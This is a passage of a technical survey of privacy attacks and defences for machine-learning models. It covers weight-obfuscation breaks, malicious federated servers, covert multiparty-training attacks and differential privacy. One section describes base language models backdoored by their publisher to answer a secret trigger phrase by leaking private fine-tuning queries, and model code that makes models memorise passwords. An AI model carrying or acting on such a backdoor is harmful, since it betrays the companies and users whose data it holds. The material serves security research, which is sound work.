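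Li and colleagues tested five ways to split a model, which protected its early, middle or late layers, its largest weights, or its nonlinear steps. The attacker combined the exposed weights with the public model that the company had fine-tuned, then trained the result using queries equal to less than 1% of the original training set. The copies were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those of an attacker who saw only the model's answers, compared with 4.57 times when nothing was protected.

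The public model weakens the protection because it already contains a good approximation of what the TEE hides. Fine-tuning also spreads small changes over the whole network, so the exposed weights contain much of what the company added. Li and colleagues instead propose TEESlice, which splits the model before training. The public model runs unchanged on the GPU, and the company trains only small private slices that stay in the TEE. In their tests, this protected the model as effectively as putting all of it in the TEE, with no measurable loss of accuracy and about a tenth of the computation that other splits need.

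Other designs disguise the weights instead. The TEE gives the GPU a transformed matrix W̃, the GPU multiplies the inputs X by it, and the TEE converts the result back to XW. The transformation has to be much cheaper to undo than the original multiplication, which rules out most strong disguises. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, show that seven published schemes all fit one formula:

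W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

S changes a few entries, L adds a low-rank matrix, D rescales the columns and Π shuffles them.

Rescaling and shuffling columns doesn't change their directions. Suppose the public model has the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and fine-tuning turns them into (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). The TEE multiplies the first by 3 and the second by 5, then swaps them, so the GPU receives (0.5, 5) and (3, 0.3). The device's owner can see that (0.5, 5) points almost the same way as the public column (0, 1). Shrinking it to that column's length gives about (0.0995, 0.995), which is very close to the private column (0.1, 1).

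An attack called ArrowMatch used this weakness in 2025. Its inventors also proposed a defence, ArrowCloak, which adds a different multiple of one secret vector v to each column:

w̃ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv

This hides the direction of each column, but v affects all of them. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, estimate v's direction from the singular vectors of the exposed matrix, project it away and match what remains to the public model. They need no queries or training data. Across six combinations of model and task, they matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. Their copies of three classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of test inputs.

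ArrowCloak's designers argued that recovering the weights was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much of modern cryptography. Liu and colleagues explain that the designers had only rewritten ArrowCloak's equation so that it resembled Learning with Errors. To support their claim, they needed to prove that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors.

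Using more secret vectors weakens the attack. With 64 vectors, the copy of a two-class BERT model agreed with the original on 95.5% of inputs. With 512, agreement fell to 48.1%, no better than guessing. But for BERT's 768 × 768 matrices, removing a mask of rank 512 takes 2 × 768 × 512 multiplications per token, a third more than the 768² that the TEE was supposed to avoid.

Many schemes also change their secret transformation regularly so that an attacker can't collect many observations of the same one. Zhou and colleagues turn this against the defence, because each change shows the device's owner the same weights under a new disguise. Their attacker follows the protocol and records at least four versions. It then takes these steps:

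1. Find which columns correspond across versions, by testing which groups of columns are linearly dependent.
2. Take two versions at a time and find the directions that separate groups of their columns have in common. These directions come from the low-rank masks. With two such pairs of versions, calculate the masks and subtract them.
3. Match the columns to the public model by direction and restore their lengths.
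4. Fine-tune the result on at most 1% of the usual amount of task data, labelled by querying the protected model.

Against a scheme that used all four disguises, the copies averaged 90.0% accuracy over ten combinations of model and task. An attacker with the true weights averaged 91.1%, and one who fine-tuned the public model on the same small dataset reached 62.5%. The largest model had only 1.5 billion parameters, but the linear algebra the method relies on doesn't require a small model.

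Zhou and colleagues suggest a stronger disguise that mixes rows and columns, which reduced the copies' average accuracy to 62.2%. They tested it only against their existing attack, which assumes that columns stay whole, and don't claim that it would resist an attack designed for it. Given how ArrowCloak fared, a company shouldn't treat that result as proof of security.

### Identifying the public model

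All these attacks on disguised weights start from the right public model, which the owner may not have named. Finlayson and colleagues show that outputs can identify it. Every model's logits lie in a subspace determined by its own matrix W, so a single full output is enough to identify which of several known models produced it. Changes in this subspace can also reveal that a provider has updated its model.

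Activations let an auditor compare models more directly. Dong and colleagues consider an auditor who doesn't know a private model's weights but can submit texts and see the activations. Most companies adapt a public model because training from scratch is expensive. The length of the activation vectors rules out public models of other widths. The auditor can run the same texts through the remaining candidates and look for activations similar to the private model's, since fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. Dong and colleagues use the match to build a substitute model for recovering users' prompts, but it would equally help someone who wants to copy the private model. An owner who shares activations for a safety audit should assume that the auditor can find out where the model came from.

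### A split with a proof

In *SLIP-SEC*, Jain, Lokam and colleagues (2025) try to replace the cycle of disguises and attacks with a definition and a proof. The owner splits each weight matrix into a sum, W = W_C + W_D, keeps W_C on a trusted machine, and gives W_D to an honest-but-curious host, which does most of the computation.

They call a split *safe* if W_D is of practically no use for copying the model. More exactly, whenever an efficient attacker with W_D and black-box access can build a copy whose expected loss is at most 1 + ε₁ times the original's, some efficient attacker with black-box access alone can build one whose expected loss is at most 1 + ε₂ times the original's, where ε₂ is close to ε₁.

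Even with a safe split, a host that saw each layer's inputs and outputs could solve for the missing weights. The owner therefore adds a random mask r to the activations a before sending them. The host returns W_D(a + r), and the owner subtracts W_D r, which it computed in advance. All the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. For example, suppose the prime is 11, a is 3, r is 9 and the host's weight is 2. The host receives 12, or 1 modulo 11, and returns 2. The owner subtracts 2 × 9 = 18, or 7 modulo 11, and gets −5, or 6 modulo 11, which is the correct product of 2 and 3. Whatever the activation was, the host would have been equally likely to receive any number from 0 to 10.

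Jain and colleagues prove that the host sees only W_D, the model's input, its output, and values that look like random numbers. The proof holds even if the host has unlimited computing power. It covers networks of fully connected layers, and they say the protocol extends to other linear layers followed by a nonlinear step.

The proof assumes that the split is safe. In practice, the owner keeps the parts of W with the largest singular values, which Jain and colleagues call a heuristic. The attacks on TEEs suggest a way to test it. If the model was derived from a public one, the host could fill in the missing part with the largest components of the public weights. The definition of safety covers such an attacker, but no theorem shows that the split would withstand one.

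How much the owner must compute during inference depends on when it prepares the masks. The companion paper, *SLIP* (2024), reports no loss of accuracy and little extra computation during inference, with delays coming mainly from the network. But the proof requires a new mask every time, and computing W_D r for each mask takes as much work as the multiplication that the owner outsources to the host. The owner can do this work before a query arrives.

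In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) measured how much new masks slow down a similar system that protects Llama 3 8B with a TEE. Computing each mask's effect during inference raised the time to the first token from 3.6 to 187 seconds. The faster version combined a few stored masks, and an attacker who sent chosen inputs could recover the secrets of one layer in about six minutes.

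### Shards that stop fitting together

Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026), in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, address a different setting, in which many volunteers train and run a model together and each holds a few consecutive layers. The code and data can be public, but nobody should obtain all the weights, so that the group can charge for access. The main threat is a participant who repeatedly leaves and rejoins under new names until they have collected every part of the model. They may do their share of the computation faithfully each time, but using false identities goes beyond honest-but-curious behavior.

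The defence changes the weights regularly without changing what the model computes. Let V be the last weight matrix of one part and U the first of the next. The participants pick a random invertible matrix T, make these replacements and then discard T:

V ← VT and U ← T⁻¹U

The product VU stays the same. For example, if V is 2 and U is 3, their product is 6. Multiplying V by 2 and dividing U by 2 gives 4 and 1.5, and repeating the step with 5 gives 20 and 0.3. Each pair still multiplies to 6, but the V from the first change and the U from the second multiply to only 1.2. In a transformer, the connections that skip over layers make each part depend on the changes at both of its ends, so the attacker has to collect all the parts at nearly the same time.

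Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines, and the network runs ten copies of a model with ten parts. Without the defence, the attacker could expect to see every part after about 100 rounds. With the defence, Long and colleagues' approximate formula gives the attacker a chance of about 6 in 10 billion of seeing every part over a million rounds.

The changes had little effect on model quality or resource use in tests on models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. After 10,000 changes at 32-bit precision, the perplexity of two language models had risen by less than 0.01. At lower precision, participants have to keep a high-precision copy of the weights to stop rounding errors from building up. A change every 30 seconds added about 3% to inference time, 0.1% to network traffic and 10% to GPU memory. In training, the changes added 1.6% to running time and less than 1% to memory use.

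Long and colleagues considered two ways an attacker could make mismatched parts fit. One uses the activations for the same inputs before and after the changes, X and X′. These are related by X′ = XT̂, where T̂ is the combined effect of the changes the attacker missed. With enough independent inputs, the attacker can solve for T̂, just as it could for an unprotected layer. Long and colleagues consider such repeated inputs impractical to obtain and easy to prevent. A real service would still need to check whether many prompts begin with the same standard instructions, because in a decoder these produce the same activations regardless of what follows.

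The attacker can also join the parts as they are and repair the model by training. For Llama 3.2 1B, this took at least 60% of the computation needed to train a model from scratch to the same perplexity. In that test every layer was a separate part, so there was a mismatch at every boundary. Larger parts would leave fewer mismatches and might take less computation to repair.

The guarantee assumes that most participants are honest. Long and colleagues simulated the network on a single machine, so delays in a real network could differ. They also acknowledge that preventing anyone from assembling the weights makes the model less safe, because nobody can then inspect the weights or disable the model.

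## What changes when the party departs from the protocol

Almost every attack described so far works for a party that follows the rules. The usual reason for considering only such parties is that cheating could damage their reputation, and contracts and audits add to the deterrent. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) describes how designers apply this argument to joint training, where they expect cheating to disturb the result visibly, for example by lowering the model's accuracy on test data. Protocols that withstand cheating also need more computation and communication, which gives designers a practical reason to avoid them.

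Contracts and audits deter a party only if it thinks that somebody would notice a breach. How likely that is depends on the setting.

### Altered models in federated learning

A passive server can only use the gradients that honest training produces. Closed-form attacks on gradients, for example, need units that only one record in a batch activates, and ordinary networks have few of them. A malicious server can choose the weights so that different records activate different units. The client still trains as agreed, but on a model that the server has designed to leak the client's data. Diana and colleagues assume in their attack that clients apply the parameters they receive without checking them.

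Early versions of this attack added a layer at the start of the network. Clients can easily block this because they know the agreed architecture. Wang and Li (2025) point out in *Hear No Evil* that common software raises an error or ignores the extra parameters when the client's own model has no such layer.

In *ARES* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the server changes only the weights and biases. It first recovers the activations that enter a fully connected layer inside the network, then reconstructs the image from them. The activations often contain too few numbers to determine an image on their own, but natural images are compressible, so the server looks for the most compressible image that fits the activations.

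The table compares ARES with the best of four passive gradient-matching attacks on a four-layer convolutional network. The values are peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR) in decibels. A PSNR of 19 corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 11% of the range from black to white, and a PSNR of 40 to an error of 1%.

| Images | Batch size | Best passive attack | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 32 | 19.1 | 104.9 |
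| ImageNet photographs | 64 | 19.0 | 90.7 |
| ImageNet photographs | 256 | Failed | 41.6 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 32 | 17.7 | 106.6 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 64 | 16.1 | 67.4 |
| Lung and colon tissue | 256 | Failed | 33.1 |

With a score above about 60, the copies are exact for practical purposes, because the error is smaller than the rounding in an ordinary image file. Each score is an average over a batch, so a score of 41.6 may combine near-perfect copies with failures. An image with an error of 11% can still be recognisable, so the gain is clearest at a batch size of 256.

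The comparison leaves out the passive attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, which recovered nearly all of a batch of 128 ImageNet photographs from a fully connected network, but less than a fifth of a batch of 256. On that kind of network, departing from the protocol therefore helps mainly with larger batches. Gong and colleagues calculate that ARES would recover over 80% of a batch of 384 from two layers of 1,024 units each. Their tests with several local training epochs used batches of only eight.

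A malicious server can also get around secure aggregation, which is meant to show it only the sum of the clients' updates. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021), the server sends different models to different clients in the same round. The target gets the unaltered model, and every other client gets one that always produces a gradient of zero. If 99 of 100 clients contribute zeros, the sum is the target's update.

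This works for any number of clients, even if the aggregation protocol is perfect. Proofs for such protocols, including those that allow for malicious parties, assume that an attacker can't tamper with an honest party's input. In federated learning, that input is an update the client computes from the server's parameters, so the server can influence it. The proofs are still correct for the aggregation protocol, but they don't cover the system that combines it with training.

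### Whether a client would notice

Clients can detect many of these attacks if they check for them. Carletti, Foggia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested four attacks that earlier work had described as stealthy or had not properly checked. In their method, a client compares each new model with its own model from the last round it joined. The client looks for layers whose units are nearly identical or closely related, sudden rises in the loss, and a collapse in gradient size.

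The checks caught every altered model in all 22 settings tested. With standard thresholds, they also flagged 34% of honest rounds in the worst setting. More cautious thresholds cut this to about 4%, and the checks still caught nearly every attack. Over 200 rounds, a client would then refuse about eight honest models, which is probably an acceptable nuisance.

ARES wasn't among the four attacks, and Gong and colleagues didn't test whether clients would notice it. But it gives all the units in one layer the same weights, and the checks detect that pattern, so the published version would probably fail against a client that used them.

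Wang and Li go further and argue that no such attack can be both highly effective and stealthy in realistic federated learning. SEER, the hardest attack to spot, learns its altered weights through training and can recover an image from a batch of 512. They argue that SEER depends on batch normalisation and on clients taking a single local step, and many federated systems avoid both. The argument is persuasive for existing attacks but is weaker evidence about future ones, whose designers will know what clients check.

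Inconsistent models need a different check. Clients could detect any inconsistency by comparing fingerprints of the models they received. A client that inspects its own update would easily spot a gradient of zeros, but Pasquini and colleagues also describe a subtler version of the attack. It affects very few parameters, perhaps two out of millions, and shows only whether the target's batch contains something the server is looking for, such as a particular record. Comparing fingerprints would be easy for four cancer centres but impossible for thousands of phones that communicate only with the server.

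### Hidden errors in secure multiparty training

In secure multiparty training, several servers train a model on secret shares of the data owners' records. Jagielski and colleagues examined what a server can do if it cheats only by adding an error of its choice to the result of a multiplication. Nearly all protocols secure only against semi-honest parties allow such errors.

Although the server can't see the numbers it is changing, it can make the model train on one record as if that record had the wrong label. This turns the record into an outlier, which is easier to identify by membership inference. After training, the attacker applies a version of LiRA to the finished model. The table shows the attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

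| Data and model | Honest training | With added errors |
|---|---|---|
| Texas hospital records, logistic regression | 3.0% | 76.0% |
| Texas hospital records, neural network | 0.8% | 46.6% |
| Shopping records, logistic regression | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| Shopping records, neural network | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Photographs of clothing, logistic regression | 0.2% | 4.8% |
| Photographs of clothing, neural network | 0.2% | 2.3% |

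Accuracy fell by at most 2% on the clothing photographs, but by 8% on average for the neural network trained on shopping records. The attacker can use smaller errors and accept a weaker attack. The other parties also have no honestly trained copy to compare with, so they may attribute a moderate drop to difficult data.

The abstract describes the risk of detection as essentially zero and also mentions reconstructing exact training data, but no single attack achieved both. In the reconstruction attack, the server made one record's gradient so large that it overwrote the weights. The recovered images differed from the originals by an average of only 1.7% to 3.6% of the pixel range, but the model's accuracy fell to 10%, no better than guessing, which everyone would notice. Jagielski and colleagues add that a party might still do this if it valued the data more than its reputation.

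The membership attack has limits too. A server that doesn't know the order of the training records can't choose whose record to expose. The researchers also simulated the protocol instead of running it, and they used small models, though small models are typical because secure training takes so many resources. The results still undermine the argument from reputation, because a server can gain a lot without doing anything the others would recognise as cheating.

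### A base model prepared in advance

The publisher of a public model can prepare it before release to leak the private data a company later uses to fine-tune it, even if the company does the fine-tuning on its own computers. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to respond to a secret instruction by repeating user queries from their training data. After fine-tuning, the models still responded to the instruction, but repeated the company's private queries instead. The publisher needs only to use the finished product as a customer and read its text output.

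The researchers prepared four models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and fine-tuned them on 5,000 examples of general or financial questions. In the best case, the publisher recovered 76.3% of the queries word for word without knowing anything about the dataset. When it knew the queries' opening words, it recovered up to 94.9%. The attack requires the company to compute the training loss on the queries as well as the answers, which several popular fine-tuning tools do by default.

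On general questions, preparing a model with 7 billion parameters raised the share of queries that the same instruction extracted from 9.1% to 39.6%. The company would have trouble noticing the preparation, because the prepared models did as well as the originals on standard tests. Asking a model to repeat its training queries sometimes exposed the preparation, but not when the secret instruction was a meaningless phrase. In that case, an ordinary request extracted 6.2% of the queries, close to the 4.6% from an unprepared model.

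Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, repeated the attack with four models and two sets of maths and coding questions, and got much lower rates. The attack recovered between 0.2% and 4.5% of the questions almost word for word, and beat ordinary fine-tuning in only four of the eight combinations of model and question set. One reason may be that they generated about 40,000 outputs per model, while Zhang and colleagues generated 2,000 for each of up to 300 opening words. Opening words may also reveal less about a maths problem than about a general question. The 76.3% figure therefore shows what is possible under favourable conditions and shouldn't be used as an estimate for a typical company.

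In the same experiments, a contributor who supplied about 2% of the fine-tuning data did better than the publisher in every combination, recovering 1.3% to 8.4% of the other contributors' questions, compared with 1.2% to 2.4% when nobody interfered. The planted examples looked like ordinary requests for practice questions, and the best filter tested found only 39% of them. Such a contributor may not be breaking the protocol, which usually specifies how a party processes its data but not what the data must be.

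The code that comes with a model also needs scrutiny. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (2026) describes altered model code that makes the model memorise secrets, such as passwords for online services, during local fine-tuning. The attacker later extracts these secrets by querying the model.

### Covert parties and collusion

Cryptographers call a party *covert* if it is willing to cheat but wants to avoid being caught. This often describes a company more realistically than "honest-but-curious" or "malicious" does. A protocol for covert parties can leave cheating possible if it makes detection likely enough to deter them.

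Suppose that a protocol checks a random fraction α of all multiplications, and a server tampers with p of them. Its chance of escaping is

(1 − α)^p

One of the attacks by Jagielski and colleagues, which corrupts a model's predictions, changes about 1.5 million multiplications. Checking one in 50,000 multiplications would leave the server about one chance in ten trillion of avoiding detection. But if an improved attack needed only 1,000 changes, the server would avoid detection 98% of the time. The researchers expect attacks could work with far fewer changes, and they don't know how to build an efficient check of this kind.

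The same reasoning applies to a federated server if only some clients inspect their models. If one client in ten does, 50 clients attacked at random will almost certainly include one that checks, but a server that targets only the records of one particular hospital has a 90% chance of going undetected.

Parties can collude while following the protocol, but a server that departs from it can collude more easily by creating fake clients, called sybils. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) includes sybils in its survey of attacks on federated learning. If only one real client took part in a round, the server can subtract its fake clients' updates from the securely aggregated sum to recover the real client's update. A protocol that tolerates 50 colluders among 100 clients therefore offers little protection if one organisation can register 99 of them.

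### When a semi-honest analysis is enough

A semi-honest analysis is enough for a party that can't influence what others compute from their private data, such as someone who downloads a model after training has finished. A federated server, a server in multiparty training, the publisher of a base model and a contributor of training data can all influence that computation.

If a party can tamper with the protocol, an honest-but-curious analysis is adequate only if the victim would notice the tampering before releasing any private information, and the party would lose more by being caught than it would gain from the information. A cancer centre can reasonably rely on these conditions if it checks every model before training on it and its partners have signed contracts under their own names. The analysis is not adequate for a user whose activations pass through the computers of anonymous volunteers,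 because a volunteer who is caught can return under another name. In every case, the analysis has to cover the largest group of participants that one organisation could control or persuade to cooperate.

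## Defences and what they cost

A defence against an honest-but-curious party has to reduce what that party can learn from the values it legitimately receives. Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect those values. Cryptographic methods hide some of the values, while other schemes disguise them, which is faster but gives less certain protection.

### Limiting the influence of a record

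Suppose that M is a training method with some randomness, and that the datasets D and D′ differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that one record can hardly change how likely any result is. The δ term is a tiny allowance for exceptions.

The usual way to train such a model is DP-SGD, which changes the ordinary training step in two ways. It clips each record's gradient, shortening any gradient longer than a limit C to length C, and it adds Gaussian noise to the sum over the batch:

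θ ← θ − (η/B) · ( Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise )

Here gᵢ is the gradient of record i and B is the batch size. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). Clipping stops an unusual patient's record from moving the sum by more than C, and noise proportional to C makes a shift of that size hard to detect.

The definition directly limits membership inference. Let S contain all the results for which an attacker would flag a particular record as a member. The probability of S is the true positive rate if the record was in the training set and the false positive rate if it wasn't, so

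TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With a negligible δ and an FPR of 0.1%, the limits are:

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No limit (the formula gives 298%) |

Swapping D and D′ gives a second limit, TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − FPR − δ), but at ε = 8 it still allows a TPR of 99.97%. A model trained with ε = 8 may leak very little in practice, but only experiments can provide evidence of that.

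Differential privacy with a small ε limits what any attack, including one not yet invented, can learn about a single record, even if the attacker knows all the other records. Training to reduce overfitting also made LiRA less successful without lowering accuracy, but it gives no such guarantee.

The same inequality limits extraction, because generating text from a finished model doesn't use the training data again. At ε = 2, one record can make a given output at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from δ. If a model that never saw a patient's record would produce the patient's six-digit number once in a million attempts, training on the record could raise that to about seven in a million.

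*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google language model with 1 billion parameters, pre-trained entirely in this way with ε at most 2 and δ about 10⁻¹⁰. Each step used about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.61 times the clipping limit, which is too small to hide a sequence by itself. Choosing batches at random provides the rest of the protection, because an observer doesn't know which of the 100,000 steps used a particular sequence.

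In a test of discoverable extraction on about a million training passages, the model never reproduced a 50-token suffix, even when the researchers allowed 10% of it to differ. All the ordinary Gemma models they compared it with reproduced some passages. The cost shows up in its scores on standard tests:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
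| Sentence completion (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social reasoning (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that privately trained models now perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The drop is largest on trivia, as expected, because differential privacy limits what a model can learn from a handful of documents, whether they contain an obscure fact or a private detail. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found the same weakness in VaultGemma's writing. On scientific topics, 39.5% of its facts were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. On AI topics, the figures were 43.2% and 51.9%. Some of the gap may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 architecture and training data.

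VaultGemma's guarantee covers a single sequence, not a whole document or all the data about a person. Some documents appear up to seven times in the training data, each copy counts separately, and a long document fills several sequences. For k sequences, applying the definition k times gives a guarantee of kε with a larger δ. Someone whose details appear in four sequences therefore has a guarantee of ε = 4 × 2 = 8, which puts no useful limit on membership inference at an FPR of 0.1%.

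A hospital with thirty notes on one patient has the same problem. It can instead clip the combined gradient from all of a patient's notes and calculate ε per patient. The model then learns less from patients with many notes, or training needs more noise. Protecting a whole hospital in a federation of four would be even harder, because the noise would have to hide about a quarter of the data.

Who adds the noise also matters. If a federated server adds it after averaging the updates, the privacy guarantee covers the released model, but the server has already seen the exact updates. If each client adds enough noise to protect itself, the total noise is much larger and the model is less accurate. Clients can avoid this by each adding a small share of the noise, as long as the server sees only the sum of their updates.

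### Limiting what each party sees

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the clients' updates. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 7 and 3. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. If A and B choose 10, A and C choose 4, and B and C choose 6, then A sends 5 + 10 + 4 = 19, B sends 7 − 10 + 6 = 3, and C sends 3 − 4 − 6 = −7. The server adds these to get the correct total, 15. Real protocols work modulo a large number, so that each message looks random, and need extra steps in case a client drops out.

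Secure aggregation requires little computation, but the sum can still leak training data. If four clients each send the gradient of 32 short film reviews, the server's average is the same as the gradient of one batch of 128. DAGER recovered batches of that size almost perfectly from Llama 2 7B gradients. Secure aggregation would then hide which client a review came from, but not the text of the review.

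Parties can also compute on values that none of them can read. In additive secret sharing, two parties each hold one share of every secret, like PRICURE's workers. To add two secrets, each party simply adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, describe the usual method, which uses random numbers u, v and w = uv that the parties also hold only as shares. To multiply x by y, they reveal x − u and y − v, which look random, and use the identity

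xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + u(y − v) + w

Both parties know the two differences and hold shares of everything else, so each can calculate its share of xy.

Homomorphic encryption instead lets one party calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. It needs less communication than secret sharing but more computation. With either method, the nonlinear steps of a transformer take most of the time. *Private Transformer Inference in MLaaS* reports that they take more than 85% of it in one system based on secret sharing and about 60% in one based on homomorphic encryption. Some designers replace the exponential function in attention with a square, which is much faster but changes the model so much that they have to retrain it. According to Zheng and colleagues, cryptographic systems in 2024 needed several minutes and gigabytes of traffic to produce one token.

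Encrypting only part of a model saves much of this work. Mazzone, Everts and colleagues (2024) applied this approach to federated learning in *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes*. They first adapted known attacks to an adversary who sees only some layers, and found that membership inference depended mostly on the later layers and model inversion on the first ones. The membership result makes sense because an attacker can't compute a record's loss directly without the last layer. In one case, encrypting a single layer reduced membership leakage 17.8-fold, and training was about four times faster than with every layer encrypted.

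That was one of the best cases. The networks were small, and the researchers trained some of them on reduced datasets to make them leak more, so there was more leakage to remove. Which layer to hide also depends on the threat, because hiding the last layer does little against inversion. Anyone who relies on this defence should also test it against an attacker who trains a substitute for the missing layer, as attackers did in split training.

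*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses partial encryption to protect a finished model that a hospital runs on its own computers. The model's owner finds a small set of neurons that the model needs to perform well, and encrypts only those. This cut time and memory by up to 97% compared with encrypting the whole model.

Only the owner can decrypt, so the hospital must send it the encrypted neurons' results for every batch of images. The hospital first multiplies them by a random value, then reverses this when the decrypted results come back. The owner therefore sees activations computed from patients' data, and the multiplication does little to hide them. If the hospital multiplies a whole vector by one random number, (2, 5) might become (6, 15), which points in the same direction. Zeros stay zero even if the hospital uses a different random number for each entry.

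The owner's secrets are also at some risk, because the hospital sees the inputs to the encrypted neurons and their decrypted outputs. If all those neurons are in one linear layer, an honest-but-curious hospital can solve for their weights, as it could for any other hidden linear layer. Encrypting neurons in several consecutive layers would make this harder.

Trusted hardware and the masks in SLIP-SEC also limit what a party sees during the computation. But none of these methods removes information from the trained model. Once partners receive the unencrypted weights, they can run LiRA and the white-box membership attacks, extract memorised text from a language model and, in favourable cases, reconstruct images from a small classifier. LiRA and RMIA work even if partners can only query the model. A federation that plans to release its model therefore needs differential privacy as well as encryption.

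### Adding noise to activations

In split inference, a user could add random noise to the activations before sending them to the server. Fan and colleagues tested this on Qwen3 0.6B against their inversion attack, ActInv. At noise levels from 0.0001 to 0.1, at least 94% of the tokens the attack reconstructed were correct. At a noise level of 1, fewer than 5% were correct, but the model no longer worked. Asked why some people enjoy being scared, it wrote about the profitability of an investment. Setting the smallest 70% of the activations to zero was not a much better defence, as 70% of the reconstructed tokens were still correct on general questions and 84% on medical ones.

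Geometry helps explain why random noise fails. Suppose each activation vector has 4,096 numbers, and the user adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. The noise vector has a length of about 6.4, which can seriously disturb the server's calculation. But an attacker choosing between two candidate tokens is affected only by the noise along the line between their activations, where its standard deviation is still 0.1. If the two activations are 1 apart, the noise along that line has to reach 0.5 towards the wrong one to cause an error, which almost never happens.

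PriPert, the defence that Fan and colleagues propose, searches for a direction in which adding noise to the activations causes a large error in the reconstructed input but only a small change in the server's output. Noise of a given size gives much more protection in directions that the user's layers shrink, because an attacker who works backwards through those layers magnifies it. These directions are suitable as long as the server's layers aren't sensitive to noise in them.

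In the example about being scared, ActInv recovered nothing recognisable at PriPert's strongest setting, yet the model still answered the question. Fan and colleagues report that PriPert reduced ActInv's success considerably more than the other defences, with little loss of quality. However, PriPert is designed to mislead attacks that match activations, like ActInv. A server operator who knows about PriPert could instead apply it to their own texts and train a translation model like Dong and colleagues' on the altered activations. The results against ActInv don't show how well PriPert would work against that attack.

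*OSNIP* (Cao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also uses a secret key that the server doesn't have. A trusted third party trains a small network that uses the key to turn each embedding into one almost at right angles to it, while keeping the model's predictions nearly the same. The threat model includes a server that knows the model's weights and tries to match embeddings to tokens, which is stricter than assuming an attacker unaware of any defence. Changing the embeddings this much defeats an attacker who looks for the nearest token, but a trained attack might still work.

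Another limit of PriPert and OSNIP is that the server still produces the answer in plain text. An answer about the side effects of chemotherapy, for example, reveals a good deal about the question.

### Why shuffling failed

PermLLM avoids the slowest cryptographic steps by revealing activations in a shuffled order. One party computes the nonlinear functions on the shuffled values, and the parties then reverse the shuffle under secret sharing. This reduced the time per token to about 3 seconds for a model with 6 billion parameters. Zheng and colleagues argued that revealing the shuffled values was safe in practice because thousands of numbers can be ordered in an almost infinite number of ways.

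*An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can recover a prompt without working out the permutation. Like SipIt, its vocabulary-matching attack uses the model's weights to recover the prompt one token at a time, comparing each candidate's activations with the observed ones. The attack starts with the tokens a language model rates most likely, so it tries only about 100 per position and takes around two minutes for a 50-token prompt.

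If a defence shuffles the values inside a vector, the attacker can sort both the received vector and each candidate token's vector before comparing them. For example, a user's activation of (0.7, −1.2, 0.3) might reach the attacker as (0.3, 0.7, −1.2). The correct token produces the original activation, so both vectors sort to (−1.2, 0.3, 0.7). A wrong token might produce (0.6, −1.0, 0.5), which sorts to (−1.0, 0.5, 0.6) and doesn't match.

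Some schemes also shuffle token positions. In a decoder, exactly one vector depends on the first token alone, so the attacker compares every candidate token with all the vectors until one matches. The attacker then removes that vector and looks for the one that depends on the first two tokens, and so on. With both kinds of shuffling, the attack recovered 97.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 prompts exactly, depending on the model and layer. *Hidden No More*, the conference version of this work, reports that the attack remained effective against defences based on noise.

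Thomas and colleagues conclude that PermLLM and two similar schemes, STIP and Centaur, are insecure. However, in PermLLM as Zheng and colleagues describe it, the shuffled values go to the user, who already knows the prompt. In STIP, they go to the server, which can run the attack. The designers of STIP and Centaur also cited a theorem to argue that shuffled activations reveal less about the input than a random projection onto a single number does. Thomas and colleagues reply that even a single number can be enough to distinguish candidate tokens.

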